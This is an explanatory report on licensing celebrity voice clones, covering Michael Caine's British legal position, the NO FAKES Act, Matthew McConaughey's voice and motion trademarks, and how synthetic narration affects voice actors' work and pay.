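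AB 1836, which took effect on the same day, covers dead performers. California already let heirs control the use of a dead celebrity's voice in advertising and on products for 70 years, but films and other creative works were largely exempt. Under the new law, anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead performer into a film, programme or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. This makes estate voices more valuable, because a producer who wants Judy Garland to narrate a drama now has a legal reason to seek her heirs' consent.

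### Caine's position in Britain

Caine lives in Britain, where people have no general right in their name, face or voice. His main option would be passing off, a claim that protects a trader's goodwill against misrepresentation. He would have to show that he has a valuable reputation, that an advertisement misled people into thinking he had endorsed a product, and that this harmed him.

Celebrities have won such cases. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won in 2002 against a radio station that had doctored a photograph to show him holding one of its radios, and the singer Rihanna later won against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture on it. There is less case law on voices. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop a Heinz television commercial in which another actor imitated his voice. The first judge thought it would be a grave defect in the law if a company could use someone's voice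 for profit without consent, but he still refused a temporary injunction, as did the Court of Appeal.

Passing off depends on deception, so a clear announcement that the voice is an imitation could defeat a claim. Britain's performers' rights cover recordings of a performance but not imitations of it. Data protection law gives living people some say over recordings of themselves, and perhaps over a clone, but it wasn't designed for licensing. A British client who pays for Caine's voice is therefore buying protection from a weaker claim than an American client would face, though Caine's fame would support his claim.

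The British government asked in a consultation that opened in December 2024 whether Britain should have a personality right. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government promised further consultation on digital replicas but did not create one, so for now Caine's voice has more legal protection in Tennessee than in Britain.

### The NO FAKES Act

Protection in the US still varies by state, but a Senate bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), would add a national minimum. It would give every person, famous or not, a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. The bill doesn't cover human impersonators, so a claim like Midler's against Ford would still depend on state law.

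Under the bill, the right would be property that a living person could license but not sell outright, and creditors couldn't seize it. Oetken's opinion shows why the limit on sales might matter. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau signed over his intellectual property to a society before he died, and the society later used it to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

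After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death. For each renewal they would have to show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Under the committee's version, a film or recording that is still on sale counts as such use, which makes the condition easier to meet.

The 70-year limit would exclude several people whose voices ElevenLabs has offered. Mark Twain died in 1910, Thomas Edison in 1931 and Alan Turing in 1954. James Dean, one of the first four estate voices, died on 30 September 1955, so the 70-year period ended six weeks before the marketplace opened. His estate would have to rely on state laws, some of which give longer protection. Judy Garland died in 1969, and her heirs could claim the federal right until 2039 if they registered it within 90 days of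 the law taking effect.

An individual who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company at least $25,000. Labelling the voice as AI-generated would not be a defence. Websites would have to remove a replica as soon as feasible after receiving a valid complaint, and those that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads of the same file. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

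Companies that make cloning software would face much less risk, because they would be liable only for products designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, products with little other commercial use, or products they marketed for that purpose. If someone cloned Caine's voice without permission using ElevenLabs' ordinary tool and posted the result, Caine could sue that person and send a complaint to the website, but he probably couldn't sue ElevenLabs under this bill for supplying the tool.

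The exceptions cover news, commentary, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and biographical works that don't give the false impression that the person took part. Brief or trivial uses are also exempt. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

The bill would preserve state claims that existed on 2 January 2025. That date was probably chosen to include California's two laws, which had come into force the day before. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, notes that the bill would also preserve the ELVIS Act. It would therefore block some future state laws without replacing the ones performers already rely on.

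### A licence like Caine's under the bill

Suppose the bill became law and Caine signed a new agreement with ElevenLabs on 1 March 2028. It would have to meet three conditions.

The agreement would have to be in writing and signed by Caine himself. The bill senators introduced in May 2026 allowed an authorised representative to sign for a living adult. The committee removed that option, but an estate's representative can still sign for someone who has died.

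The licence could last no more than ten years, until the end of February 2038. If the contract specified 20 years, the second ten would be invalid. Caine would turn 105 that March, so the cap would have little practical effect for him. It would matter a great deal to a 25-year-old actor who signed away their voice for life before becoming famous.

The licence would also need a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", a phrase that also appears in California's AB 2602. "Any use in any medium" would probably fail. A better clause might read: "Reading texts aloud to individual listeners in the ElevenReader app; and audio advertisements, audiobooks and documentaries that Sir Michael has approved one by one." The second half is clearly safer, because the first describes a setting but lets the listener choose the words. A court might accept the first half as specific enough, but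 nobody can be sure yet.

Read literally, the signature rule applies to every licence of a living person's voice, so Caine would have to sign the raincoat maker's licence too, even if his representative had handled everything else. ElevenLabs might argue that his main agreement already authorised the use and that the client's contract merely carries it out. If that argument failed, the marketplace would need a living star's signature for each eight-week radio campaign. That would slow business down, but it would also ensure that the star had personally agreed to each campaign.

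After a licence expires, finished recordings can stay in use if the licence allows it. ElevenLabs could perhaps keep an audiobook like the *Odyssey* in its catalogue after 2038, but it would need a new licence to generate another. The raincoat maker's advertisement would still have to stop airing after eight weeks.

The bill leaves the fee to negotiation, along with any right for the actor to approve scripts, withdraw early or have the model deleted. A contract could therefore meet every requirement in the bill and still be a bad deal for the actor. Caine's existing agreement wouldn't have to meet those requirements, because the bill would create liability for conduct under a licence only if the parties signed the licence after the bill became law.

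### Free speech and the sponsors' replies

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reported that three Republican senators nonetheless raised concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech. One of them, Ted Cruz, wanted to be sure political satire would be safe.

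The law makes an exception for satire, but a website may remove satire before any court rules on it. Suppose a comedian posts a sketch in which a clone of a senator's voice reads out the senator's voting record as a bedtime story, and the senator's office complains. Most companies would take the sketch down, because that avoids liability, while leaving it up risks a judge deciding that it isn't satire.

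The sponsors' main answer is a procedure for objecting, which they added in 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists it as a protection for free speech, alongside an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The comedian could send the website a counter-notice, and the website could restore the sketch unless the senator sued. Anyone who sent a false complaint without considering the exceptions in good faith would owe at least $25,000.

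The penalty is a serious deterrent, but the counter-notice is less useful than it sounds. The comedian would need a notary to witness the signature and would have to agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. The website would have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the sketch, which is a long time in the last month of an election, and it could choose not to restore it. The bill reduces the damages for a website that reasonably believed a clip wasn't a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire, which is the more likely mistake.

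The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected more broadly to the 2025 version, arguing that the bill would push websites towards automatic filters that can't recognise parody and make it too easy to unmask anonymous critics. The 2026 text would still let a rights holder get a subpoena for a poster's identity from a court clerk, using a copy of the complaint and a sworn statement of purpose, before any judge has looked at whether the clip was lawful.

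These objections mostly concern the takedown system, not the right itself. Congress could keep the licensing rules and the right to sue while requiring websites to restore a clip after a valid counter-notice, or requiring a judge to approve subpoenas. Donaldson reports that the senators with concerns agreed to work with the sponsors before a full Senate vote.

### Bryan Lourd's case for the bill

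The bill has support from groups that often disagree about AI, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the big record companies, YouTube and OpenAI. ElevenLabs isn't on the sponsors' list of supporters. Technology companies also have a business reason to support the bill, since it protects general-purpose tools and sets out what platforms must do to avoid liability.

In November 2026 Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, urged Congress to pass it in an essay for The New York Times. According to TheWrap's summary, his examples included a dental advertisement with a younger, AI-generated Tom Hanks, and voice actors who made recordings for research and later found that they had been used to create commercial clones, much as Lehrman and Sage describe. Lourd wants people to control replicas of themselves, to be able to give or refuse consent, and to be paid. He says that Hollywood isn't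 afraid of the technology and points to artists who already choose to license themselves to AI companies.

That last point supports him less than he suggests, because Caine's deal shows that licensing can happen without a federal law, at least for a star with good lawyers and the protection of state law. The better argument for the bill is people like Sage, who got $400 and then had to rely on a New York statute that has no equivalent in many other states.

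Lourd also argues that Congress doesn't need to invent a new framework, because it can extend familiar principles of copyright, contracts and licensing, as it did for photographs, films and sound recordings. The comparison is a bit misleading because those were new kinds of work, whereas a voice isn't a work, which is why the actors' copyright claims over the clones' speech failed. The bill borrows copyright's takedown system but creates a new right over a person's identity. An agency that earns commission on its clients' deals would benefit from such a right, as would the clients.

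### Where the bill stands

BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, recorded no action in the Senate after 24 June 2026, when the bill went onto the calendar of measures awaiting a vote. In November, Lourd was still asking Congress to pass it. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the House's companion bill by late June.

National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) reports that this Congress is in its last three weeks, with government funding due to run out on 12 December. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

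According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), this is the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, counting a 2023 draft. Democratic control of both chambers from January probably won't hurt its chances much, since it has sponsors from both parties. But two of its Republican backers, Thom Tillis and Bill Cassidy, will have left the Senate, and the committee's unanimous vote won't carry over, so the new Congress would have to hold its own.

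## McConaughey's trademark registrations

McConaughey's lawyers began applying in December 2023 to register short clips of him as trademarks, rather than wait for Congress to create a federal right in a person's voice. By the end of 2025 his company, J.K. Livin Brands, held eight new US registrations. The Wall Street Journal made them public in January 2026, two months after the ElevenLabs announcement. The registrations cover two spoken phrases and two very short pieces of video, much less than headlines such as Thubron's *Matthew McConaughey is trademarking himself to keep AI in check* suggest.

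### The eight registrations

J.K. Livin Brands registered each of the four clips twice, once for downloadable recordings and once for entertainment services. Two of the clips are sound marks, which are trademarks that consist of a sound, and the other two are motion marks, which consist of a short moving image. The dates below come from Gleanmark's *J.K. Livin Brands, Inc.*, a listing of the company's trademark filings.

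| Clip | Filed | Registered for recordings | Registered for entertainment services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: "Alright, alright, alright" | 21 December 2023 | 16 December 2025 | 21 October 2025 |
| Sound: "Just keep livin', right? I mean, what else are we gonna do?" | 4 and 5 December 2023 | 21 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 |
| Motion: McConaughey on a porch, 7 seconds | 4 and 5 December 2023 | 2 September 2025 | 21 October 2025 |
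| Motion: McConaughey by a Christmas tree, 3 seconds | 22 December 2023 | 12 August 2025 | 21 October 2025 |

Some press accounts date all eight approvals to December 2025, but only the last one came that month.

The catchphrase comes from the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*. According to The Independent's *Matthew McConaughey trademarks iconic catchphrase in war on AI deepfakes*, the registration describes how he says it. The first syllable is lower in pitch than the second in the first two words and higher in the last ("al-RIGHT, al-RIGHT, AL-right", with capitals for the higher pitch). The official description of the porch clip, reproduced in trademarkregistration.app's *Serial Number 98296825*, has McConaughey standing in a white shirt with the sea behind him, raising his arms, opening them wider, glancing to the side and putting a hand on his hip.

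The recordings category covers downloadable audio and video about self-help, human growth and spirituality, as well as comedies, dramas and television series. The services category covers personal appearances, live acting, and film and television production. Neither category lists advertising work or the licensing of a voice clone. The self-help recordings are fairly close to what McConaughey publishes in *Lyrics of Livin'*, so the registrations fit his newsletter business better than they fit the kind of work Caine's clone is used for.

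### What a trademark protects

A trademark identifies who is behind a product. Someone who hears NBC's three-note chime, for example, knows which network is broadcasting. National Law Review's *Look What You Made Me File* lists the chime and the roar of MGM's lion among the sounds that have been on the US register for years. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2023) explained in a presentation on refusals that it must refuse anything that doesn't identify the applicant's goods and distinguish them from other people's. A mark's owner can stop others from using it, or something similar, in ways likely to confuse buyers about who made or approved a product, but can't stop every use.

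Bess Morgan, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told Schliep (2026), in *Look What You Made Her Do*, that a sound mark covers "a discrete phrasing of words said in a certain way" and doesn't extend to everything said in the same tone or pitch. The right of publicity is broader. It comes closer to letting McConaughey object to any sentence spoken in his voice, at least where someone uses the voice commercially.

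### His lawyers' theory

Jonathan Pollack, the attorney on the applications, argued in Schliep (2026), *McConaughey Not 'Alright Alright Alright' With AI Fakes*, that registration can get McConaughey into federal court. The other side would then have to challenge the mark's validity, whereas the owner of an unregistered mark has to prove it.

The presumption of validity matters more than access to federal court. Federal law already allows suits over unregistered marks and false endorsement, so McConaughey could have sued in federal court without registering anything. But the presumption would spare him from proving at the outset that his catchphrase works as a brand.

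His lawyers also hope the marks will deter people. In a podcast from the law firm Lowenstein, the trademark lawyer Matthew Hintz said that registration makes a warning letter stronger and ignoring it riskier, even if a court might later find that the mark didn't cover the clip. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, points out that big online platforms often recognise only registered trademarks or copyrights when they handle complaints. Using the marks in these complaints may be the most useful part of the plan, because a fake clip can spread widely in a day and a lawsuit takes months or years.

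The most ambitious part of the theory is that a clone might infringe the marks without repeating a registered phrase exactly. Pollack compared an imitation of McConaughey to a hamburger seller who puts up half of the golden arches. He thought McDonald's would probably win a case against the seller, because "the consumer might still think it comes from McDonald's".

Neither he nor his colleague Kevin Yorn presents this as settled law. Yorn said he didn't know what a court would decide, "but we have to at least test this", Thubron reports. The lawyers had no example of anyone misusing McConaughey's likeness with AI when the news came out, according to The Morning, so they had no one to sue at that point.

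### The theory applied to three clones

Suppose a company sells a $40 audio course on finding your purpose, and its advertisement opens with a clone of McConaughey's voice saying "Alright, alright, alright" and then gives the price. This would be about as strong a case as the registrations could support, because the phrase and the pitch pattern match, the product is a self-help recording, and buyers could easily think McConaughey is behind it.

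The case gets harder if the company sells truck tyres, which are unrelated to the registered categories. McConaughey would have to show that buyers thought he had approved the tyres. He could also argue dilution, which lets the owner of a famous mark stop uses that weaken or tarnish it even when nobody is confused. But as Hintz points out, the mark itself has to be famous, and McConaughey's own fame isn't enough. Either way, the registration doesn't add much, because false endorsement and publicity claims already cover fake endorsements.

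Pollack's analogy works well for a clone that says "alright" twice instead of three times, or gets the tune slightly wrong, because half of the golden arches still copies part of McDonald's sign. But the main reason to clone a voice is to produce new sentences, and the analogy works badly for those. If the clone says, "I listen to this course every morning, and I've never slept better," it copies none of the registered words and doesn't follow their pitch pattern. The sentence shares only the speaker with the sound mark.

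Josh Gerben, a trademark lawyer who tracks celebrity filings, was at first more optimistic, telling the Los Angeles Times in April 2026 that any AI voice similar to the one in a registered clip could in theory violate the trademark (*Taylor Swift seeks further protections for her voice and likeness*, 2026). By November he was more careful, writing in *Julia Louis-Dreyfus Files 4 Trademarks to Fight AI Infringement* (2026) that courts might protect only the particular words spoken and hadn't yet ruled on the question. McConaughey would still have a good claim against the course company, but mostly under the older laws. Nicole Townes, a lawyer Schliep interviewed, thought the right of publicity would probably protect him more broadly than the marks.

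The trademark claim could be even weaker if the clone narrated the whole course, because the voice would be the product itself, as in the Lovo case.

In the third case, a fan posts a free parody in which McConaughey's clone tries to assemble a flat-pack wardrobe and says "Alright, alright, alright". The marks probably wouldn't let him sue, although The Independent reported that they would let him act against misuse online even when a video isn't selling anything. Frank D'Angelo, also of Loeb & Loeb, told Schliep that ordinary people playing with AI tools wouldn't be targets for infringement suits, since the law requires commercial use that confuses consumers. Parody also has stronger free-speech protection than advertising, as The TMCA notes. The fan's position is less certain if the video earns advertising money, which Hintz calls a grey area.

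A cautious website could still remove the fan's video after a complaint, a risk that satire would also face under the NO FAKES Act. The deterrent Hintz values would then harm someone who had probably done nothing unlawful.

### The Tiger Woods case

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over prints of the golfer Tiger Woods. In 1998 the artist Rick Rush painted Woods in three poses to commemorate his victory at the 1997 Masters. A publisher, Jireh, issued 250 large prints at $700 and 5,000 smaller ones at $100. Woods's licensing company, ETW, sued. It had registered the name "Tiger Woods" for products including art prints, and it also claimed trademark rights in every image of him.

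ETW lost on both points. In *ETW Corp. v. Jireh Publishing, Inc.* (2003), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Jireh had used Woods's name fairly, to describe what the print showed. The court also refused to treat Woods as a "walking, talking trademark". It reasoned that countless photographers and artists had made pictures of him, and that nobody could reasonably believe all those pictures came from Woods. The court said that, as a general rule, a person's likeness can't function as a trademark.

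The court did accept that a particular image could be a mark if its owner consistently used it on specific goods, which may help McConaughey. It cited an earlier case in which a court found that a single picture of Elvis Presley probably qualified. McConaughey's lawyers registered particular clips for particular products, so they avoided ETW's most obvious mistake. But once they argue that the clips protect his voice in general, their claim is close to ETW's claim about Woods's face.

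The ruling doesn't settle the matter for voices. One of the three judges dissented, and courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow it. But it suggests that McConaughey's claims will do better the narrower he keeps them.

### Critics of the registrations

The most thorough criticism comes from Buckland and Chelliah (2026), research assistants to Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who specialises in the right of publicity. In *Much Ado About McConaughey*, they found the press attention puzzling. McConaughey's lawyers had said he was the first actor to use trademarks against AI misuse, which may be true, but celebrities have long used trademark law to protect their identities. The singer Lizzo won the right to register a catchphrase in 2023, and the musician DJ Khaled has registered his. McConaughey wasn't new to it either, since J.K. Livin Brands had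 registered the words "Alright alright alright" for clothing in January 2018. Rothman similarly told a newspaper, quoted in Currier (2026), that the sound clips were "not entirely novel".

Buckland and Chelliah also list the claims McConaughey could already bring, including false endorsement and infringement of unregistered trademarks. He could probably also sue under the law of Texas, where he lives, for the taking of his name, likeness or voice. Pollack's best answer is that registration brings a presumption of validity, which none of those claims has. That's fair, but it makes the registrations a procedural advantage rather than the new kind of protection the headlines described.

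Their third objection is that the marks may not be valid. Consumers would need to hear "Alright, alright, alright" as a sign of who made a recording, and many may hear only a famous film line. The studio might also have rights in the line, even though McConaughey says he improvised it. The motion marks look weaker still, because few people who saw him standing on a porch would take it for a brand.

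Practising lawyers also raise a doubt about use. A US trademark depends on use in commerce, meaning that the owner actually sells something under it. J.K. Livin Brands applied for the porch mark in December 2023 but claimed first use only from 3 January 2025, according to trademarkregistration.app. US law allows a company to apply before it starts using a mark, but the gap suggests that the company wanted the registration before it had any product to put the clip on. After receiving the evidence of use, the trademark office sent a further objection in June 2025, then registered the mark that October. In *How To Trademark A Guy In 8 Ways* (2026), IP Law Group expects a defendant to raise the same issue in court.

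William McGeveran, a law professor at the University of Minnesota whom Hintz quotes, called trademarks "the wrong tool" for a real problem. Pollack's reply to this sort of criticism is practical. He told Schliep that, with no uniform law against AI misuse, his side would rather do something than sit around wringing its hands. That is a good reason to file, since registration costs little next to a film star's income, but it doesn't show that a court would agree with him. Preetha Chakrabarti, another lawyer in the same article, thought the threat of a federal lawsuit could be a significant deterrent. That seems about right, since the threat could deter people even if the marks weren't certain to win in court.

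### The reported patent application

Pollack also told Schliep that McConaughey has a patent pending on his voice. This would be stranger than the trademarks, because patents protect inventions, such as machines or processes, and a person's natural voice isn't an invention. The application may instead cover a technical method, perhaps for producing or verifying his voice, but Pollack didn't describe it. A pending patent is only an application, so for now it gives McConaughey nothing he could enforce against a clone.

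### Registering the marks while investing in ElevenLabs

Some people found it odd that McConaughey, an investor in a voice-cloning company, was seeking protection against clones. Attack of the Fanboy's *Matthew McConaughey just hit AI with a massive legal bomb* jokingly suggested in its headline that he had forgotten about his investment. People have used the company's tool to imitate others without permission. Unlike most people whose voices could be cloned, McConaughey has lawyers and a trademark portfolio to protect him from such imitation.

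McConaughey's side sees no conflict between the trademarks and his use of AI. "We embrace AI, invest in it," Yorn told The Independent, adding that progress should have boundaries. McConaughey said he wanted to know that whenever anyone used his voice or likeness, he had approved it. Fortune (2026) quotes his advice to other performers to "own yourself", because moral objections to AI wouldn't last. His lawyers also had a commercial aim, telling Variety that the marks would protect him as he developed new opportunities with AI, according to the Associated Press's *Taylor Swift files 3 new trademark applications* (2026).

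This second reading explains his conduct better. Someone who might license his voice has good reason to make unlicensed copying risky, and so does ElevenLabs. Hintz thinks neither training a model on McConaughey's voice nor supplying the tool would normally infringe the marks, so they are also unlikely to hurt the company. The criticism about everyone else still stands, but it applies to his investment and would be just as strong if he had never registered a trademark.

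Buckland and Chelliah suggest that publicity was a further motive, since it helped both McConaughey and ElevenLabs. That could explain the timing of the press coverage, but it explains the trademark applications less well, because his lawyers filed them almost two years before ElevenLabs announced his deal.

### Imitators and enforcement

Other celebrities soon filed applications too. On 24 April 2026 Taylor Swift's company applied to register a stage photograph and two sound marks, "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor". Her representatives didn't explain why, but it is reasonable to infer that AI was the motive. *Can Trademark Law Protect Voice and Likeness From AI?* (Abramovitch, Chernyak and colleagues, 2026) reports that her applications were still pending in August. It also reports that in June Lionel Richie filed four applications, including one for the spoken words "Easy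 like Sunday morning", and the Backstreet Boys' company filed one for the group introducing itself.

Gerben names the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel as another and describes four applications that the actress Julia Louis-Dreyfus made on 20 November 2026. One is for the spoken introduction to her podcast, one for her image, and two for scenes from *Seinfeld* and *Veep*. He thinks the scenes face serious legal problems, because trademark law doesn't give actors ownership of every memorable performance. Her podcast introduction and Swift's greetings look more promising because they identify who is offering something to listeners, which is what trademarks normally do, while McConaughey's catchphrase started as a line of dialogue.

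McConaughey is not known to have enforced any of the eight marks, and no court has ruled on whether a mark like his covers other sentences in the same voice. A lawsuit by the basketball player LeBron James may show how courts treat an easier kind of case, in which a company is accused of faking a star's endorsement. James sued the makers of Bron, a sports-betting research app, in federal court in Manhattan on 17 November 2026. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, an advertisement showed an AI-generated figure with his tattoos and voice scrolling through the app in a locker room, and that it reached about a million views before it came down. He may be able to win without a court deciding how much protection a registered phrase provides.

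## What licensed star voices mean for other voice actors

Few voice actors could afford a lawsuit like LeBron James's. Most are unlikely to turn up in fake advertisements anyway, because the public doesn't know their names, but an audiobook narrator, for example, may lose work because a publisher has found a cheaper AI voice. In the statement that ElevenLabs published, Caine said the technology was about amplifying voices, not replacing them, and about "opening doors for new storytellers everywhere".

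For that to be true of a particular recording, three things would have to hold:

1. The star would not have done the job in person.
2. Nobody would have hired another actor to do it.
3. Cheaper audio creates work that didn't exist before.

Licensed star voices matter most to other voice actors when one of them would otherwise have got the job. The claim that these voices create new work is ambiguous, because a cheap recording can be new without anyone being paid to perform it.

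### The Spanish newsletter

McConaughey doesn't speak Spanish, so he couldn't have recorded the Spanish audio made with his voice clone. The clone took work from another voice actor only if he would otherwise have hired one.

McConaughey could have hired a Spanish-speaking narrator for his newsletter. At the time of the deal, the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had a minimum rate of $103 an hour for dubbing films, with at least two hours' pay per session. That rate doesn't cover newsletters, but at a similar rate, an issue would cost roughly $200. ElevenLabs charges $2.20 a minute for its newest dubbing model, or about $14 an issue, assuming each is 1,000 words long.

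McConaughey could have afforded to pay a narrator $200 an issue at any time, yet his newsletter seems to have had no Spanish audio before ElevenLabs supplied it. So he probably wouldn't have hired a narrator, and the Spanish audio neither took work from an actor nor created any. The only new work is in translating and checking the text, assuming people do that.

The same reasoning doesn't hold for his films, because Spanish-speaking actors have long dubbed American films. A version in the star's own cloned voice would take over one of their jobs. Running a 100-minute film through the dubbing model costs $220, about what one union actor earns for the shortest possible session. A studio would still have to pay for translation, checking and mixing, as it does now.

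### The *Odyssey* and the raincoat advertisement

The 19th-century translation of Homer's poem that ElevenLabs used is out of copyright, so anyone may record it. Caine probably wouldn't have recorded it himself. ACX's *Narrate an audiobook*, a guide from Audible's marketplace for hiring narrators, allows about two hours of recording for each finished hour. At that rate, a 13-hour audiobook would take about 26 hours in the studio, and even part of that would be a lot to ask of a 93-year-old.

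ElevenLabs probably wouldn't have hired a human cast either, since it made the recording to show authors what its AI could do. But a free *Odyssey*, released just before a major film of the story, competes for listeners with paid recordings, so narrators who earn royalties could lose money even though nobody turned them down for a job. Nobody has measured this effect. The recording was also aimed at authors who might otherwise pay a narrator.

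Caine's claim is weakest for advertising. A radio advertisement needs a voice, so if the hypothetical raincoat maker couldn't license Caine's, it would almost certainly pay another actor to read the script.

ElevenLabs markets its ordinary voices partly as a way to avoid booking actors. In a post about what contributors to its Voice Library have earned, the company says game developers can cast characters "without booking a single studio session". The post also features Brad Barlow, who runs the programming at an Idaho radio station and uses ElevenLabs voices in nearly all the audio he produces there, including commercials. Barlow has no staff, so he might otherwise have read some of those scripts himself, but radio commercials are traditional work for voice actors, and the AI voices very likely replace some work that actors would have been paid for.

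### Narrating a 90,000-word book

Audiobooks have no single union minimum, because SAG-AFTRA has more than 65 separate agreements with publishers and producers. ACX's threshold is a usable substitute. A narrator hired for a flat fee there must charge at least $250 per finished hour for the job to earn contributions to the union's health and retirement funds, according to ACX's *SAG-AFTRA Health & Retirement Contributions*. ACX also estimates that performers read about 9,300 words an hour:

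finished hours = 90,000 / 9,300 ≈ 9.7

narrator's fee = 9.7 × $250 ≈ $2,420

The contribution comes out of the narrator's fee, which leaves about $2,120 before tax and a small handling charge. For new narrators, ACX allows 6.2 hours of recording, editing and checking per finished hour. At that rate, the job takes 60 hours and pays about $35 an hour.

ElevenLabs charges by the character, at $0.08 per 1,000 for Eleven v4. Assume six characters per word, counting spaces:

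characters = 90,000 × 6 = 540,000

synthetic narration = 540 × $0.08 ≈ $43

That is less than a fiftieth of the narrator's fee, but it covers only one version, which nobody has listened to. A careful author might generate everything three times and pay someone to check the result. The table includes the cost of both, based on a checker who earns $30 an hour and takes 1.2 hours per finished hour of audio, which is ACX's estimate for a human recording.

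| | Human narrator | Ordinary AI voice |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | $2,420, including editing and checking | $130 for three versions |
| Checking | Included | $348 for 11.6 hours |
| Total | $2,420 | $478 |

Whether the AI voice replaces anyone depends largely on how well the book sells. If the author nets $5 a copy, human narration pays for itself after 484 copies and the synthetic version after 96. The AI edition of a book that will sell 200 copies replaces nobody, since the author would probably never have hired a narrator. At 2,000 copies, sales would easily cover a human narrator, but the author can now save about $1,900 by not hiring one.

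One of ElevenLabs' success stories falls between these two cases. Simon Patrick published his daughter Abby's 70,000-word first novel but couldn't afford an audiobook at more than $3,000 a title, so in 2023 he fed the text into ElevenLabs' software in pieces. Her books were selling well, according to the company, so he might eventually have hired a narrator.

Producing the same 90,000-word book in Caine's voice would require a marketplace licence at an undisclosed fee. That gives narrators some protection, since few authors with small budgets could presumably afford him. But a listener who already owns the e-book can load it into ElevenReader and hear Caine's clone read it for free instead of buying the audiobook. At 9.7 hours, the book just fits into the free plan's monthly allowance.

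### What audiobook buyers are paying for

So far, nearly all American audiobook revenue has come from human-narrated books. *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (Price, 2026) gives the results of two surveys for the industry's trade body. Publishers' revenue rose 9% in 2025, and AI-narrated books brought in 0.03% of the total, or about $730,000. Only 16% of audiobook listeners had heard an AI-narrated book, and the share willing to try one fell from 70% to 61% in a year.

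The number of titles on sale grew 43%, to more than 750,000, much faster than revenue. Holloway, in *US Audiobook Sales Grow 9% to $2.43 Billion*, attributes much of this growth to AI narration and finds the 0.03% figure hard to believe. Both that explanation and the figure could be right if most AI titles hardly sell. If 100,000 of them shared $730,000, each would have earned about $7. The survey may also miss self-published audio and free listening. Friedman notes that Audible recently announced more than 50 million minutes of AI audio listening, which equals only about 83,000 complete plays of a ten-hour book.

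Holloway's other point is more worrying for narrators. If titles grow by 43% and revenue by 9%, the average title earns about 24% less than the year before. Much of that drop could come from new titles that sell almost nothing and don't affect other books' earnings. But royalties will fall if the new titles draw listeners away, and publishers may offer lower fees if they expect each recording to earn less. These surveys don't cover narrators' earnings, so we can't tell from them whether either is happening.

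Overall, the figures support Caine's claim that cheaper audio leads to recordings that would not otherwise be made, but they give much weaker support to the idea that it creates paid work for performers.

### How many actors have lost work

In a survey by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2025), nearly 15% of voice actors said they had lost work to synthetic voices. A year later, 21% knew they had lost work, according to NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), whose headline repeats the older number.

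These surveys suggest an increase but can't measure it precisely. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) collected 1,379 responses between 22 January and 22 February from people reached through social media, Facebook groups and NAVA's contact list. Actors angry about AI may have been more likely to answer. But many actors never learn why a client stopped calling. Some respondents said their regular work had ended with little or no notice and they didn't know why. Others heard from the client that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, or came across a copy of their own voice in public.

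Evidence from elsewhere points the same way but is thinner. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes Chinese actors who lost contracts to unauthorised clones and had trouble proving it in court. In Britain, The Stage covered a report that combined surveys of performers, musicians, authors, illustrators and photographers from 2023 to 2025 and found job losses and falling incomes across the arts. The report is advocacy for a change in the law, and its combined findings don't isolate voice work.

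Companies that sell AI voices describe a healthier market. Voices (2026), a platform for hiring voice actors, says almost 40,000 professionals take part in its AI work and that 80% of its top earners make money from it. It doesn't say how much they make, so the 80% could include people who did one small AI job. It also claims a network of more than four million professionals, so about 1% of them would be doing AI work.

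Voices also describes an advertising campaign for the payroll company Deel, in which an agency cast a professional actor and, with her consent, used an AI version of her voice in several languages. McConaughey's newsletter uses his voice in the same way. If the campaign would otherwise have used a different actor for each language, she gained partly from work that those actors lost.

### What ElevenLabs' Voice Library pays

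The closest an unknown actor can get to Caine's deal is a listing in ElevenLabs' Voice Library. Contributors upload a professional clone of their voice, and customers use it without asking permission for each project. ElevenLabs says it had paid contributors $11 million by November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later, with over 10,400 people earning.

Divided equally, the $11 million from those six months comes to about $1,060 per contributor, or $176 a month. Earnings are surely very uneven. Simon Patrick earns a full-time living from his clone, "Christopher", and the animation actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the library than from her previous five years of acting. ElevenLabs chose these examples and hasn't published a median, so the typical contributor may well earn much less than $176 a month.

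ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), the contract that contributors accept, bases payment mainly on how many characters of text customers generate with the voice, what those customers pay for their plans, and how much notice the contributor gives before withdrawing it. Contributors earn nothing when free customers use their voices. ElevenLabs decides which factors count, guarantees no earnings and can end anyone's payments at its discretion, although it advertises "terms the creator sets".

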